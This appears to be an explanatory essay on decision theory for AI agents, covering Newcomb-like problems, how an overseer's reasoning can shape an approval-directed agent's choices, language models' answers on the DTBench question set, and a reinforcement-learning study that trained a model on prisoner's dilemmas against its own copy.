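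- If the predictor tosses a coin instead of predicting, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing is worth $501,000. The EDT agent and the updateless agent take both boxes, while the habitual one-boxer still takes one.
- In the transparent version, the EDT agent takes both boxes on seeing a full one. The other two take one.

A designer who ran only one of these tests would be unable to tell two of the three agents apart.

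### Choosing a policy after looking

Looking inside the agent helps only if the designer knows what to look for, because an agent may compare whole policies and still not be updateless. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) makes this clear. The paper draws a decision problem as a graph of causal influences and pairs each variable with a node for the mechanism that sets its probabilities. For a decision, that mechanism is the decision rule, which is the whole policy when the agent makes only one decision. The predictor responds to the rule, so an arrow runs from the rule to the mechanism behind the prediction.

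In their transparent Newcomb's problem, the predictor has to forecast what the agent would do on seeing a full box. If it forecast the actual choice instead, an agent that took both boxes when the million was there and one box when it was missing would prove it wrong every time.

The table compares two rules when the predictor is right 99% of the time. Under either rule, the agent takes both boxes if the second one is empty.

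| Rule on seeing a full box | Chance that the box is full | Expected winnings before looking | Winnings given a full box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | 99% | 0.99 · $1,000,000 + 0.01 · $1,000 = $990,010 | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | 1% | 0.01 · $1,001,000 + 0.99 · $1,000 = $11,000 | $1,001,000 |

An agent that sees a full box, updates on it and then picks the best rule is using the last column. It chooses to take both boxes, as it would if it compared the two actions, because its choice of rule can't affect its winnings through the prediction once it treats the contents as known.

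An agent that ignores the observation but still compares the two actions by their causal effects reasons as CDT does in the ordinary Newcomb's problem and takes both boxes. To reach the answer in the third column, the agent has to both choose a rule and leave the observation out of the calculation. So a designer who found a search over policies inside a trained network would still have to find out which probabilities the search used.

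MacDermott and colleagues classify six theories in this way, including CDT, EDT and functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of every copy of its decision procedure.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version | Prisoner's dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
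| FDT that updates | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The last column matters for the evidence from language models. In a prisoner's dilemma with a copy, the agent observes nothing before it chooses, so each theory gives the same answer with or without updating. Updateless CDT defects because physically changing one agent's rule would not change the copy's rule.

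### When the reward carries its own decision theory

A trained agent's choices may also reflect the reasoning of whoever calculates its reward. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that tries to maximise a score from an overseer. The overseer scores the agent's action by calculating its expected utility, and may follow a different decision theory from the agent.

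Which theory governs the agent's behaviour depends on what the overseer sees:

- If the overseer sees the outcome, the agent's theory governs. Once the overseer has counted the money, the action provides no further information, so both kinds of overseer give the same score.
- If the overseer sees only the action, the overseer's theory governs.

The second case can make a CDT agent one-box. Suppose the overseer uses EDT and never sees the investment that the winnings go into. The predictor is right 90% of the time, and the sums are again $1,000 and $1,000,000.

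1. If the agent one-boxes, the overseer infers that the box was full with probability 0.9 and gives a score of 900,000.
2. If the agent two-boxes, the overseer infers that the box was full with probability 0.1 and gives a score of 100,000 + 1,000 = 101,000.
3. The agent knows that its action can't change the contents of the box. But the action does cause the score, and one-boxing causes a higher one.
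4. The agent therefore one-boxes, although it follows CDT throughout.

Conversely, even an EDT agent two-boxes if its overseer uses CDT, because that overseer always scores two-boxing higher. If the overseer could see the money, the CDT agent would two-box and the EDT agent would one-box, whichever theory the overseer used.

A designer who wants the overseer's decision theory to determine the agent's behavior must therefore have the overseer score each action before learning the outcome. Oesterheld notes that this makes the reward less accurate and may slow learning.

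He leaves aside how the agent learns and cases where the best policy differs from the best individual actions. But much the same reasoning applies to the transparent version. An overseer who sees a full box would score two-boxing at 1,001,000 and one-boxing at 1,000,000, whether it used CDT or EDT. If the overseer instead scored the agent's policy by its expected value before anyone looked, one-boxing would score 990,010 and two-boxing 11,000. A CDT agent would then one-box to get the higher score. Its policy would be updateless, but only the overseer would have reasoned updatelessly.

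### What language models answer when asked

Most of the evidence about language models comes from their answers to questions, not from choices that earn them a reward. Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors published a dataset of such questions in December 2024. According to *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, they found that models that were better at decision theory and more capable in general were more likely to one-box.

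The dataset's successor, DTBench, has 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Oesterheld. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, 407 of them test whether a model can reason correctly about Newcomb-like problems, and random guessing would get 40% of these right. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether the model recommends one-boxing, and have no correct answers. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answers 98% of the reasoning questions correctly. A model with that score can probably work out what several decision theories recommend, but the score doesn't show which theory it would act on.

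"Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder" also describes an informal test from early 2026 that resembles the coin-toss test for habitual one-boxers. Seven models, each from a different company, all favoured one-boxing when asked for their personal answer. In a follow-up question, the prize in the opaque box was $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to two-boxing, Qwen3-Max declined to give a personal answer, and the other four still one-boxed.

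With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is now worth about $991 and two-boxing about $1,010. One-boxing is better only if the predictor's accuracy is above about 99.95%. Grok 4 calculated nearly the same two values and chose one box anyway. The post calls this more principled than switching, but an updateless agent would switch too, because two-boxing has the higher ex ante value. Claude Opus 4.5 also kept to one box, reasoning that it would get $1,001 instead of $1,000, which is correct if the predictor never errs.

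The models that also answered the smoking lesion problem all chose to smoke. In this problem, a gene causes both smoking and cancer, so smoking is evidence of cancer but doesn't cause it. A simple EDT agent refuses to smoke, while CDT and FDT agents smoke. One-boxing and smoking together fit FDT best. But neither problem includes an observation that an updateless agent would ignore, so the answers can't distinguish FDT from a version of it that updates. The answers also come from single conversations, and according to the post, the word "personal" may have influenced them.

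### Training a model against its copy

Only one study seems to have trained a language model by reward on a Newcomb-like problem. That study, the 2026 post *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, trained Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself. Each player earned 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the cooperator lost 1, and the defector earned 2 in half of the 32 prompts and 10 in the other half. The prompts used different stories, such as two market stalls setting their prices.

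At each training step, the model answered a prompt 16 times. Each answer's score was the average number of points it would earn against the other 15. Training then made an answer more or less likely according to how far its score was above or below the group's average.

Suppose the model cooperates with probability c. Against a copy, cooperating earns 2c − 1 on average and defecting earns 2c, so defecting always scores 1 more. At c = 0.9, the scores are 0.8 and 1.8. But the ex ante value is c · (2c − 1) + (1 − c) · 2c = c, which is highest when the model always cooperates. The training method makes the same error as REINFORCE in Newcomb's problem, since it holds the copy's behaviour fixed. (With the larger reward of 10, the ex ante value is 9c − 8c², so the best policy cooperates about 56% of the time.)

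Training converged after 70 steps. One commenter said that average reward fell from 0.95 to 0.001, which would mean the model ended up defecting almost every time, and called this a catastrophic failure of the algorithm. Others replied that the trained policy does better than the original against any fixed opponent, which is all standard RL tries to achieve.

The model's written reasoning also changed. In the market-stall problem, it first reasoned that its copy would make the same choice, so it kept its price up. By the last training step, it still mentioned the copy but concluded that cutting the price was better whatever the other stall did.

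The researchers then asked the model questions that were not part of the training, and it was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On the attitude questions in DTBench, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. Only 3 of those 24 questions were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies, while another 7 involved predictors and 3 were abstract.

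But the change depended heavily on how the researchers put the question.

| Question | Answer counted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it irrational to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with a copy? | Yes | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Does LessWrong recommend irrational behaviour in that problem? | Yes | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Given that LessWrong users mostly one-box, is EDT or CDT better? | CDT | 11.8% | 25.4% |

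When the second question mentioned LessWrong, the model's reasoning tended to return to the conclusion that cooperation was rational. The model therefore doesn't seem to have switched to a different decision theory that it applies everywhere.

Defecting in the trained game doesn't require CDT either. The post points out that EDT's recommendation depends on what the model believes about its own chance of cooperating, c. If it initially considers every value of c equally likely, cooperating raises its estimate of c to 2/3 and defecting lowers it to 1/3. Cooperating then has an expected value of 1/3 and defecting 2/3, so EDT recommends defecting. One commenter who generally prefers FDT thought that FDT should probably defect here too. Since several theories allow the same behaviour, the return alone could not show how the training generalised, but the shift towards CDT on other questions is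 evidence about this.

This result is still evidence about the model's stated views. The researchers did not test whether the trained model would two-box for a reward, and they caution that their environment was very simple and that other training might easily override the effect. They also note that stronger models have so far been less sympathetic to CDT, the opposite of what this kind of training would produce. A commenter who helped develop DTBench took this as a sign that AI companies don't yet do much training of this kind.

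Changing the reward could produce cooperation without changing how the model reasons. Suppose each copy received the combined points of both. With the smaller reward for defecting, cooperating would add 1 to the total whatever the other copy did, so a CDT agent that wanted a high total would cooperate.

A commenter proposed an experiment closer to updateless choice, using Parfit's hitchhiker. In this problem, a driver rescues someone from the desert only if he expects them to pay once they reach town. An EDT agent that has already reached town won't pay, because paying is no longer evidence that it will be rescued. The commenter expected training with evolution strategies to produce a network that pays. These methods search over whole policies by testing small random changes to a network's weights. Nobody seems to have tried this with a language model. If a model did learn to pay, the next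 test could use a driver who rescues everybody and asks for money afterwards. A model with a habit of paying would pay him too, but one that compared policies by their ex ante value would not.
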